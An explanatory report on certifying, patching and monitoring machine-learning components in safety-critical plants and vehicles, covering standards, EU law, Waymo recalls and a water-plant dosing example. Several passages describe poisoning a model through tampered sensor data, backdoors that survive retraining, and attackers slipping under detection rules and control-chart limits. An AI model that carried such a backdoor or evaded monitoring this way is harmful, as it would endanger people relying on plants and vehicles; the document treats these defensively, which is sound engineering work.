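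Level D is easy to claim by mistake. The assistant that drafts work orders has no access to the plant's controls, but it could postpone calibration of the interlock's analyser, so it belongs at level C.

TR 5469 also sorts the technology itself into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards do not fully cover Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods to fill the gaps. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. A small dosing model with four inputs might qualify for Class II because engineers can test it on millions of combinations of readings. A large language model would probably fall into Class III.

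When developers cannot show compliance directly, TR 5469 has them set separate acceptance criteria for collecting the data, learning from them and producing outputs. At the plant, the first criterion might be that a sample of the archive matches the laboratory's notebooks. The second might be that repeated training runs give nearly the same doses, and the third that the model answers correctly on a test set verified by hand. These checks are useful, but TR 5469 does not convert them into a failure rate.

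The TS 22440 series is supposed to turn the guidance into requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes Part 2 as guidance and says that specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed a vote on it on 11 April 2026.

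The next edition of IEC 61508 depends on this series. According to the draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the standard will apply by itself to Class I software and together with TS 22440 to Class II software. The scope excludes Class III software, although the hardware that runs it can still have a SIL. The vote on the final text of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still listed it as in development. The new edition could therefore appear before the requirements it relies on for Class II.

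The draft of the new edition has limited coverage of attacks. Engineers will have to consider malicious actions in the hazard analysis, but the draft refers them to other standards, including IEC 62443, for security requirements. A plant could comply with both the new edition and IEC 62443 and still train its model on poisoned data, as in the earlier example of the tampered analyser.

### Aviation standards and safety cases

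Aviation has the same difficulty, because its software standards also require developers to trace each requirement to lines of code. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reports that SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, reviewed the existing ones and found them inadequate for certifying safety-critical AI. Their joint committee, founded in 2019, is writing a new standard, ED-324/ARP6983.

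The draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). In slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026, while EUROCAE's working group page listed a target of 31 December 2026. It does not seem to have been published by early December.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. The guidance replaces part of the link between requirements and code with "learning assurance". Developers define the conditions that the component must handle, show that their data cover those conditions, and check the trained model again once it runs on the aircraft's computer. This makes the data part of the evidence, which suits a trained component. But the data may cover every kind of weather and still include no deliberate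 attacks.

In a safety case, developers state a safety claim, break it down into smaller claims, and give evidence for each. An independent assessor looks for gaps. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, uses this method. It sets out what the argument has to cover but lets the developer decide how to prove each point. Its preface warns that conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

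A manufacturer might claim that its car will stop at stop signs even if someone has put a printed attack pattern on them, and cite the rooftop tests by Wang and colleagues, in which most patterns failed. An assessor could object that the cars drove far below normal road speeds and that the tests left out false signs. The manufacturer would then need more evidence or a more modest claim.

A safety case can deal with attacks more openly than a safety integrity level (SIL) can, because an attack that nobody considered shows up as a missing claim. But the result depends on the developer and the assessor. A developer looking for evidence of safety will usually find some, and an assessor who knows little about adversarial machine learning may not notice a missing claim.

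### Proving what a network will do

For small networks, engineers can sometimes replace sampling with proof. Consider a tiny dosing network with two inputs, ultraviolet absorption *u* and temperature *t*, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It calculates

*h* = max(0, 2*u* − *t*), dose = 1.5 + *h*

Suppose engineers want the dose to be at least 2.0 whenever the water is murky (*u* is 0.75 or more). The smallest possible value of 2*u* − *t* is then 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the dose is never below 2.0. This holds for every murky reading, including untested ones, so an attacker cannot find an exception.

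Real networks are harder because each unit of this kind has two cases, one where it outputs zero and one where it does not. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University presented Reluplex, a method that considers the two cases separately only where the proof requires it. They applied it to experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers had trained 45 of these networks, each with 300 units, to replace the original design's table of more than two gigabytes.

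Katz and colleagues proved that most of these networks never rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. They also found a counterexample to another rule, an input for which one network gave advice that the rule forbids. The proof is useful to a certifier, and so is the counterexample, because it shows exactly what to fix.

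Verification tools have since handled far larger networks. In 2022, an annual competition for these tools included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters and one of the largest networks in such work. But entrants had to prove a much narrower property than for ACAS Xu: that the network's answer for a particular picture would stay the same under small changes to its pixels. Such a proof does not show whether the network classifies other pictures correctly.

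A proof also needs a rule that someone can write as a formula. "Murky water needs at least 2.0" is such a rule, but nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. The proof also covers only the sensor readings, which may not match the river. If an attacker lowers the reading *u* to 0.2 on a murky day, the rule for murky water no longer applies, and the network can set a dose of 1.5 without violating anything the engineers proved.

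### European law after the 2026 amendment

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets legal requirements for AI that it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed these requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure and emergency calls. For AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

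Most of the duties apply to machinery, cars and aircraft only through the laws for their own sectors. The amendment moved machinery into this group and obliges the European Commission to add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

For infrastructure, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists AI safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under the amended definition, a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI used only to improve performance or convenience does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The dosing model would probably count even if its vendor sold it as a way to save chlorine.

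The Commission has published draft examples, which are not a complete list, in European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* and European Commission's *Essential Services*.

| Use of AI | High-risk in the draft examples? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes |
| Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Yes |
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
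| Forecasting electricity demand | No |
| Forecasting grid imbalances 15 minutes ahead | No |
| Monitoring a grid's network only for cyberattacks | No |
| Judging the urgency of emergency calls | Yes |
| Transcribing emergency calls and picking out keywords | No |

The Commission looks for a direct link between the AI and the harm. It excludes forecasts of grid imbalances, though it acknowledges that an error could affect grid stability. That may be reasonable for accidental errors, which operators can often absorb, but an attacker can time a false forecast to do the most damage.

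Emergency-call triage is high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. One of the Commission's examples is a system that only listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency and advises the call-taker. Transcription is exempt because it does not evaluate the call, although one wrong word in a transcript can describe an unarmed man as armed. Annex III does not mention weapon detection. A camera system that protects a power plant's perimeter is high-risk under the draft examples, but the same software in a school might not be.

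The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the main security duty for high-risk systems. They must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions must state their accuracy. The systems must also resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Article 15 also lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness.

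These duties cover both spoofing and compromise, which is more than IEC 61508 does. But Article 15 contains no number comparable to a SIL, so the meaning of "appropriate" depends on technical standards whose late arrival delayed the law. Among the uses in Annex III, independent bodies currently assess only biometric systems, so a vendor of AI for water or power assesses its own compliance.

A system that satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The amendment's preamble limits this to requirements that the product's declaration of conformity covers. A declaration about ordinary software security should therefore not be enough to show that a model resists poisoned data.

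The duties apply to systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly from that date on. The exemption covers a type and model rather than individual units, so a vendor that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which should cover systems in many emergency call centres.

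This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then avoid redesigns, even ones that would improve security. The amendment does not specify whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change. Whether the duties ever apply to a dosing model that a private company retrains every spring depends on this.

### What a certificate can cover

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) welcomed the law as a way to bring AI into industries that had forbidden it, with benefits such as cleaner energy. Those who want to adapt certification to AI can also cite the history of software. Functional safety once dealt mainly with random hardware faults, and engineers developed new methods when programs took over safety functions. They never proved by testing that a large program fails less than once in ten million hours, so it seems unfair to demand such a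 proof for a trained model.

This comparison is fair for testing, but there is disagreement about what can take the place of testing. With conventional software, assessors rely on decades of experience with the prescribed methods, and they can inspect the code when they have doubts. Training methods have no comparable record, and inspecting the parameters reveals little. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) calls how to verify machine-learning components in safety-critical uses an open question.

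The opposing view is that engineers need to certify only the conventional safeguards around a model. IEC 61508 already allows this. A plant may treat its control system as ordinary equipment without a SIL if it assumes at least one dangerous failure every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The dosing model's assumed rate of one dangerous failure every two years easily meets this condition. The plant can therefore leave the model uncertified and put its effort into a SIL 2 interlock, which is far less work than 34 years of testing. Runtime assurance relies on the same idea.

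This is the better choice for the water plant, as long as the plant adds a second certified device to guard against underdosing and accounts for attackers when it estimates how often it will need both devices. It does not work for a car's pedestrian detector, because no simple device can recognise a person. Refusing to certify the detector would either keep such cars off the road or leave their most important safety function unexamined.

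Where no independent safeguard is adequate, a certificate for the model is still useful if it makes a limited claim. It could state, for example, that a given version detects pedestrians in daylight at up to 30 mph, how often it missed them in testing, and which attacks the testers tried. The certificate would cover only that version, so the manufacturer would need new evidence whenever it changed the model.

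## Patching a learned component

If a certificate covers only one version of a model, the owner has a reason never to change it, but new attacks and changes in the river will eventually force an update. OT operators already have an established routine for updating conventional software.

### The ordinary patch cycle

An OT patch usually begins with an advisory, in which the vendor describes a flaw and lists the affected versions. The vendor tests the patch with its own control products, because an operating system update can break the control software that runs on it. The operator checks whether the plant uses an affected version, tries the patch on spare equipment and saves a copy of the working system. Staff install the patch during a maintenance window, when the process can stop or they can run it by hand. If the patched system malfunctions, they restore the saved copy (a rollback).

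The large power companies that run North America's high-voltage grid must meet deadlines in this cycle under CIP-007-6, a standard of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Texas RE's *Security Patch Management* (2026), a presentation from NERC's regional body in Texas, gives the two time limits. At least once every 35 days, a company must evaluate the security patches that vendors have released since its last evaluation. Within 35 days of finishing, it must either apply each relevant patch or write or revise a mitigation plan, a dated list of other steps that reduce the risk.

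A patch that appears just after one evaluation can therefore wait 35 + 35 = 70 days before the company has to act on it. Even then, the company may choose a plan with its own timetable. This is reasonable for equipment that stops only once a year, but it means the rule doesn't guarantee a patched system by any particular date. The rule also doesn't apply to water plants. NERC's *CIP-007-7*, the successor version, exempts power companies that have no high-impact or medium-impact systems.

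The evidence on how well companies keep to these limits is weak. AssurX (2026) calls CIP-007 the most violated NERC standard year after year. But AssurX sells compliance software, so it has an interest in that claim, and a violation can be a missing document rather than a missing patch.

A commentary on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, objects that the rule ignores risk. A company has to deal with every relevant patch, even those that remove almost no danger, which leaves less time for worse problems. ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018), advice from another of NERC's regional bodies, points out that the rule covers only vulnerabilities that a company learns about through a security patch. This gap matters more for AI, because if a dosing model has learned a false relationship from the plant's own archive, no vendor will ever release a patch for it,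 and the 35 days never begin.

### Pressure from AI-found flaws

AI puts more pressure on this cycle because it shortens the time attackers need, as RAND has warned. AssurX argues that the two 35-day periods make sense only if attackers wait. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws first, but each flaw they find can lead to another patch for operators to evaluate.

If the number of patches rises, companies would need more staff to complete the 35-day evaluation on time. A power company that receives 30 relevant patches in each 35-day period and needs four hours to test each one would spend 120 hours on testing. If the number of patches doubled, it would need 240 hours, which is more than one full-time employee works in five weeks. If the company can't test everything in time, it would do better to start with the flaws that attackers already exploit and can reach from outside the plant. This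 supports the objection on Energy Central, although a company still has to record why it postponed the other patches.

### Where a fix can go

An engineer can repair an AI component in the code around the model, in a rule outside it, or in the model itself.

The code around the model is ordinary software. If the program that loads the dosing model crashes on a damaged file, the vendor corrects the program and the plant installs the fix at the next maintenance window. Staff can test the fix strictly because the model has not changed. When they run last year's readings through the old and new programs, every dose should match.

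A rule outside the model is usually the quickest repair. To counter the false-river attack, engineers could program the controller to keep the last dose and call an operator whenever the ultraviolet reading falls by more than a fifth within an hour. They might write and test this rule in a day. But an attacker could avoid triggering it by lowering the reading by a tenth each hour, and a river that clears quickly will cause a false alarm. A plant that adds a rule after every incident may also accumulate dozens that interact in unplanned ways.

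Retraining changes the model's behaviour everywhere, including where nothing was wrong. Consider a model so simple that it has only two parameters, with *u* standing for ultraviolet absorption on a scale from 0 to 1:

dose = 1.0 + 2*u*

Laboratory tests show that the river needs 2.8 milligrams per litre when *u* is 0.75, but the model gives 2.5. Raising the second parameter from 2 to 2.4 corrects this. It also raises the dose from 1.5 to 1.6 when *u* is 0.25, and from 3.0 to 3.4 when *u* is 1, although nobody had found a fault at either point. An engineer could equally have raised the first parameter from 1.0 to 1.3, which would have changed the other doses differently, so neither parameter was the faulty one. A neural network has many more parameters than this straight-line model and can change its answers over a narrower range of inputs. But each parameter can still affect many answers,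 so engineers can't correct one answer and be sure that the rest will stay the same.

### Whether retraining removes a weakness

Retraining against a known attack usually reduces failures but rarely eliminates them. This was true of both Hoque and colleagues' grid detector and the vision models that read the altered 35 mph sign.

The evidence on backdoors is more discouraging. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly, and Reese and colleagues regard removal as an unsolved problem. A weakened backdoor can still be useful to an attacker. If retraining cuts the trigger's success rate from 100% to 10%, an attacker who can try 20 times, with independent results, still succeeds at least once with a probability of

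1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

Engineers can also edit a model directly, for instance by deleting the units that become active only when the trigger is present. This requires knowing the trigger or finding those units some other way, and units involved in the backdoor may also contribute to the model's normal function. Even if the trigger stops working after the edit, a slightly different one may still work.

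It is safer to discard a suspect small model and train a new one from scratch on records that staff have checked. The water plant can do this cheaply. It cannot do the same with the language model behind its office assistant, so if that model turns out to have a backdoor, the plant has to change supplier or restrict the assistant's permissions.

### Better scores and new failures

A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Suppose the plant tests two versions of a model on the same 10,000 cases. The old version makes 500 errors and the new one makes 400. The table shows how the individual cases changed.

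| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 9,350 | 150 |
| **Old version wrong** | 250 | 250 |

The new version fixed 250 cases and broke 150, so the total number of errors fell by 100. The improvement is unlikely to be luck. If the versions were equally good and the cases independent, the 400 cases that changed would split 200 to 200, give or take about 20. But the error rate would also have fallen from 5% to 4% if the new version had fixed 100 cases and broken none, so a report that gives only the error rate leaves out the 150 new errors.

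Whether the plant should install the new version depends on which cases broke. If the 150 are scattered and the doses are only slightly wrong, the update is worth installing. If the test set contains 200 flood cases and all 150 regressions are among them, the new version gets at least three-quarters of the floods wrong, and the plant should reject it even if it gets more cases right overall. An attacker will also care more about the regressions than the total. Someone with copies of both versions can search for inputs on which they disagree, much as attackers already compare patched and unpatched software to find the flaw a patch was meant to fix.

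A software update caused a regression on public roads in cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It caused this behaviour only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. With the new predictions, the software in some cars classified them as blocking the bus and moved them.

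The failure came from the combination of the new prediction software with an older, unchanged feature, so a test of the prediction software alone could have shown an improvement. Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September, found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first case. Nobody was hurt, but police and schools issued 12 citations in that time.

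### Updating a model that someone has certified

CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to keep updating their models with new OT data to make them more precise and reduce false alarms, but certification approves a frozen version. The guidance also asks operators to validate models in simulation before using them, but this tests performance and does not renew a certificate.

A frozen model gets worse as the river changes, and its owner cannot repair a weakness that attackers have learned to use. But every update can introduce regressions and gives anyone who has tampered with the archive a way to affect the new version.

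Repeating the full assessment each time is not a good answer either. Suppose the plant trains a model on records up to the end of March, an assessor needs four months to approve it, and the model then runs until its successor arrives a year later. Its newest training data are four months old on its first day and 16 months old on its last. An urgent repair would also take four months to approve.

The plant should therefore continuously measure the accuracy of a model that controls a pump, but change the model only for a stated reason, such as a measured loss of accuracy or a known attack. It also needs a way to approve those changes in less than four months. Regulators of medical devices and of cars have each developed a way to do this.

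### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. The current recommendations are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). They are guidance, so a maker can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

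Applied to the water plant, the approach would work like this:

1. The plant describes the specific changes it intends to make. It might plan to retrain the dosing model every spring on the past year's records, with the same four inputs and the same dose limits. Adding a fifth sensor would be outside the plan.
2. It writes a protocol for making those changes. FDA's earlier text, from December 2024, divides the protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. For the plant, these could cover how many records staff check against the laboratory's notebooks, which training settings stay fixed, which tests the new model must pass, and who installs it.
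3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
4. A reviewer approves the plan together with the original model.
5. Each spring, the plant follows the protocol and keeps the results. If the new model fails a test, the old one stays in service. A change outside the plan needs its own review.

The FDA's examples include software for ventilator settings. This software resembles the dosing model more than most medical AI does, because both concern the settings of a machine people depend on.

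A water or grid operator can copy the document, but finding someone to approve it is harder, because an operator does not usually submit a dosing model to a regulator before using it. An independent safety assessor could take the FDA's place, or an internal committee whose members did not build the model. An internal committee is weaker because its members work for an organisation that wants the update.

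The plan also has a security problem that matters less for accidental errors. Planned changes no longer each get a fresh outside review, and an attacker who knows the schedule can tamper with the records in time for the spring retraining. A model poisoned through the tampered analyser could pass if it were tested only on the plant's archive, so the test protocol has to include the separate test set that staff have verified by hand.

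The approach is less useful for emergencies, because nobody can describe the repair for an unseen attack in advance. A plan can still include permission to narrow the dose limits or switch to the fallback at any time. Both changes reduce the model's control over the dose, so they need less evidence than a change to the model itself.

### Approving the update process

For cars, UN Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to have a sound process for updating software, and leaves the technical requirements for systems such as brakes and steering to other regulations. The EU requires compliance with it for whole-vehicle approval. The United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, does not apply it.

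UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) first requires the manufacturer to show an approval authority that it can identify every software version and the hardware it runs on, keep hashes or similar data to detect changes, and work out which other systems depend on the one it wants to update. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to three years, and it can check compliance at any time during that period. The authority or its testers also try out the update measures on a sample vehicle before the vehicle type is approved.

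UNECE's regulation requires the manufacturer to record the purpose of every update and the functions it may affect. The manufacturer must also record whether any of those functions has a type approval, whether the update affects the requirements for that approval, and whether it asked an authority to approve the change. It must confirm that the update passed its tests and that installation will be safe and secure. If earlier test results no longer cover the updated vehicle, the manufacturer must take the matter to the authority.

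For wireless updates, the manufacturer has to tell the user what will change and whether the installation succeeded. If installing the update while driving could be unsafe, the vehicle must not be drivable until the installation is finished. If the installation fails, the vehicle has to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

These rules cover learned models fairly well, although they were written for software in general. The regulation defines software as digital data and instructions, and it counts a change of configuration parameters as an update. A new set of model parameters should therefore count too, even if the code is unchanged. Each regulation that applies to a vehicle can have its own identification number for the software relevant to that approval, so an inspector can tell whether a car has the version the authority knows about.

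Countries that apply the regulation have since adopted an amended version, the 01 series (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*), which deals more closely with updates to cars already on the road. A document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs interprets this version as requiring an identification number for every type approval that the manufacturer assesses during an update, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system.

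A water or grid operator could adopt most of this without a regulator. It could give one identification number to the approved combination of model, settings file, controller program and dose limits, and change the number whenever any of them changes. The record for each update would fit on a page or two. The question about dependent systems would remind engineers at the plant that a faster pump needs a new threshold in the monitor.

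But a good process doesn't guarantee a good model, because the regulation requires the manufacturer to confirm that an update passed its tests without specifying what a retrained model should be able to do. The list of dependencies also works best for connections between separate systems. In Waymo's school bus case, the two functions were inside the same driving system, and the problem arose only in a particular traffic situation. Engineers could have listed the connection correctly without testing that situation.

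### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's cars use learned software, but they fall under older US rules designed for defective parts. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and remedy it. The law calls this a recall even when no vehicle goes back to a workshop.

Waymo filed four recalls between May and November 2026. Information on the first two comes from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The two it filed on 19 November are covered in press reports, including The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) and *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

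| Recall | Defect | Vehicles | Remedy | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, May | May slow down but not stop for deep water on faster roads | 3,791 | Weather controls and map changes that keep cars away from such roads | Interim remedy in place on 20 April; final one still in development at the time of filing |
| Freeway construction zones, June | May enter a zone and drive through it at speed | 3,871 | Software that recognises zones better, gives them more priority and slows down | All driverless cars updated between 16 and 29 June |
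| Closed freeway lanes, November | May enter a closed lane and keep driving | 4,488 | Limits on freeway driving, then a halt to it | Interim remedy on all cars by 11 November; no final remedy by 30 November |
| Officers' hand signals, November | May drive on after losing sight of an officer who had stopped it | 4,488 | Software that responds better to manual commands | Completed on 6 November |

Waymo's remedy for flooded roads is a rule outside the model. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove into it at reduced speed. The same day, the company restricted where and when its cars could drive. This was quick because it keeps the cars away from high-risk places without requiring them to get better at judging water, but it works only as long as the weather forecast and the maps are right.

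The construction-zone defect took longer. Six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps on two days in April, and seven in the San Francisco area drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. Waymo restricted freeway driving both times. In its filing, it attributed the May cases to giving too much priority to other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Waymo did not separate these two possible failures, and it left the form's box for the cause empty, whereas a recall report for a cracked bolt would identify the bolt.

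Waymo finished updating the fleet on 29 June, 13 days after it started. A recall that depends on owners visiting a workshop could not move so fast. But Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo further limited where and when the cars could drive on 6 November, and three more cars entered a construction area on 9 November. More restrictions followed. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in the rest of the country. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reported on 30 November that the closed-lane recall still had no fix.

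Every car had the June update, but cars still drove into closed lanes. The recall system measures progress by the number of vehicles that have received the remedy. That works for a bolt, because a new bolt removes the defect from the car. With a learned component, every vehicle can have the new version and still behave dangerously in situations that the new version also gets wrong.

The school bus recall raises the same doubt. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished its 2025 update (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026). The update may still have greatly reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months before the update, and almost a year has passed since, so at a constant rate about six in seven incidents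 would have come afterwards. Still, a complete fix would have left none from this cause. Waymo says that it has improved significantly and has received no citations since March. NHTSA will look for the causes of the later incidents, which may differ from the one that Waymo repaired.

Waymo has also filed its recall reports months after it began updating the software. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), the hand-signal recall followed a crash on 8 May, and Waymo began sending out the update in mid-September, two months before it filed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), from May 2025, concerned software that the company had begun to replace six months earlier. Because Waymo owns all the cars, such delays do less harm here than they would to owners who rely on recall notices to learn that a part is dangerous.

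EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo favours further discussion of recall procedures for driving software that changes over time. There is a fair case for that, but the existing procedure has been useful because it made the company publish a dated account of each failure and gave the regulator grounds to ask months later whether the remedy worked. A water company that buys a dosing model has no comparable public record to consult.

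### A procedure for updating a model

The water plant could combine these methods in a written procedure. The figures below are examples.

1. **Record the trigger.** Staff write down why they want a change, such as a measured loss of accuracy, a successful attack or a flaw in the loading program. If a change to the surrounding code is enough, they leave the model alone and follow the ordinary patch cycle.
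2. **Limit the danger at once.** If the weakness could harm someone, staff narrow the dose limits or switch to the fixed dose the same day. This gives the engineers time to do the rest properly.
3. **Save the old version and prepare the data.** The saved copy includes the model, its settings file and the program that runs it. Staff check a sample of the new training records against the laboratory's notebooks, and leave out any period in which they suspect that a sensor was wrong.
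4. **Train and test away from the plant.** CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend starting on equipment built for testing, where simple simulations allow many quick trials, and then moving to more realistic systems that include real hardware. At the plant, that could mean connecting a spare pump controller to a simulated tank.
5. **Compare the versions case by case.** Engineers look at every regression, not just the total. They keep a separate set of cases that the new version must not break, including floods, sudden cold and every attack that an earlier update was meant to stop. If the new version breaks none of 300 flood cases, they can be 95% confident that it breaks fewer than 1% of similar ones.
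6. **Get approval.** Someone who did not train the model checks that the change falls within the plan and that the evidence for the limits and the interlock still holds. That person then signs the new version.
7. **Run both versions side by side.** The old model keeps control while the new one calculates doses from the same live readings. If they disagree meaningfully on 4% of hourly doses, staff have about one disagreement a day to examine.
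8. **Increase the new version's authority in stages.** For its first two weeks in control, the new model may move the dose no more than 0.2 milligrams per litre from the old model's figure. After that it gets the normal limits.
9. **Roll back on conditions set in advance.** Staff agree before the release on what will end the trial, such as two hand-measured residuals below 0.5. The previous version stays on the list of approved files until the trial is over, because otherwise the loading software would refuse it.

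A company with 20 similar plants can release the model to one of them first. This limits the harm from a bad version, but it finds only frequent faults. If a fault shows up on one day in 100 at each plant, two weeks at one plant would have only a 13% chance of revealing it, while a month at five plants would have a 78% chance. A month without rain would still not test how the model handles floods, so the company should keep the old version available until the new one has been through a flood.

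Rolling back is not always safe. If the plant updated the model because attackers had found a weakness in it, restoring the old version would expose that weakness again. In that case, staff should use the fixed dose until the engineers have a version that passes.

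## Monitoring, responding to incidents and retiring the component

After a new version of a model passes its trial, it may control a pump for a year or more. During that time the river can change, sensors can fail and attackers can try again. The operator therefore has to keep checking the model's results against measurements that don't come from the model or its sensors.

### What to log

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to log every input and output of an AI component with a timestamp, under an identity separate from those of staff and other machines. At the water plant, each hourly entry might contain the raw sensor readings, the dose the model requested, the dose the controller delivered, and the hashes of the model and its settings file. The plant needs to record both doses because the controller's limits can hide a bad request. The entries should go to a separate machine, where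 the model's server can add entries but not change them.

The controller also needs its own log of the commands it receives, because operators often don't know what their AI can do. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. Among AI systems in operational use, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, and respondents were unsure whether another 26% could. These systems often combine an AI platform, a cloud host and a vendor's equipment, and no single party documents what the combination can do.

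Missing logs can make it impossible to work out what happened in an incident. After attackers broke into a US utility in May 2025, responders could not tell whether the attackers had moved towards the OT network, because there were too few logs from neighbouring networks (Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026)).

Logs also have to go back far enough to show when an intrusion began. The security company Dragos found that ransomware groups spent an average of 42 days inside OT environments before striking (Infosecurity Magazine, *Significant Rise in Ransomware Attacks Targeting Industrial Operations*, 2026). In a set of older OT incidents, the average was 185 days (Help Net Security, *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet*, 2026). The dosing model needs an even longer record. If someone falsifies a reading in April,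 the plant trains the model on it the following spring and runs that model until the spring after. Two years of logs would cover this, and 8,760 short entries a year are cheap to store.

### A control chart for the dosing model

Some drift shows up in the inputs. If the river becomes murkier than anything in the training data, staff can count the readings outside the training range. But a new farm upstream might add ammonia, which uses up chlorine with little effect on the model's four readings. The model would then underdose even though every input was within the training range, so the plant also has to measure the result of the dosing.

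Suppose a technician tests the residual by hand once a day and plots it on a control chart, a graph with a line at the expected value and a limit on each side. While the model works well, the results average 1.0 milligrams per litre with a standard deviation (their typical spread) of 0.1. Staff switch to the fallback whenever a result falls outside the limits. If the results follow a bell curve and each day is independent, the choice of limits has these effects:

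| Limits | Needless switches per year | Average days to detect a fall of 0.1 | Average days to detect a fall of 0.2 | Average days to detect a fall of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 17 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.75 to 1.25 | 4.5 | 15 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 to 1.3 | 1 | 44 | 6.3 | 2.0 |

For example, a drop of 0.2 moves the average to 0.8, one standard deviation above the lower limit of 0.7. About 16% of results then fall below 0.7, so detection takes 1 ÷ 0.16 ≈ 6.3 days on average.

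The narrowest limits would needlessly send the plant into its fallback 17 times a year, and staff would soon stop trusting the chart. With the widest limits, a residual of 0.9 can go undetected for six weeks, but that does little harm. If the plant considers anything below 0.5 dangerous, the widest limits are good enough, because the first test has a 98% chance of detecting a fall to 0.5. Staff can also take a second sample when a result is outside 0.8 to 1.2, without switching to the fallback. In a real river, one day's error resembles the next day's, so the plant should set its limits from its own records.

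A cumulative chart detects small, lasting falls sooner. Each day, staff add the shortfall from the target to a running total, after subtracting an allowance of 0.05 for ordinary variation:

new total = max(0, old total + 1.0 − result − 0.05)

They switch to the fallback when the total exceeds 0.5. If every result were 0.9, the total would grow by 0.05 a day and pass 0.5 on day 11. With normal variation, this chart detects a fall of 0.1 after about 10 days on average instead of 44. Together with a matching total for rises, it causes about 0.8 needless switches a year. This chart detects a sudden large fall slightly more slowly, so the plant should use both charts.

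### How a patient attacker stays within the limits

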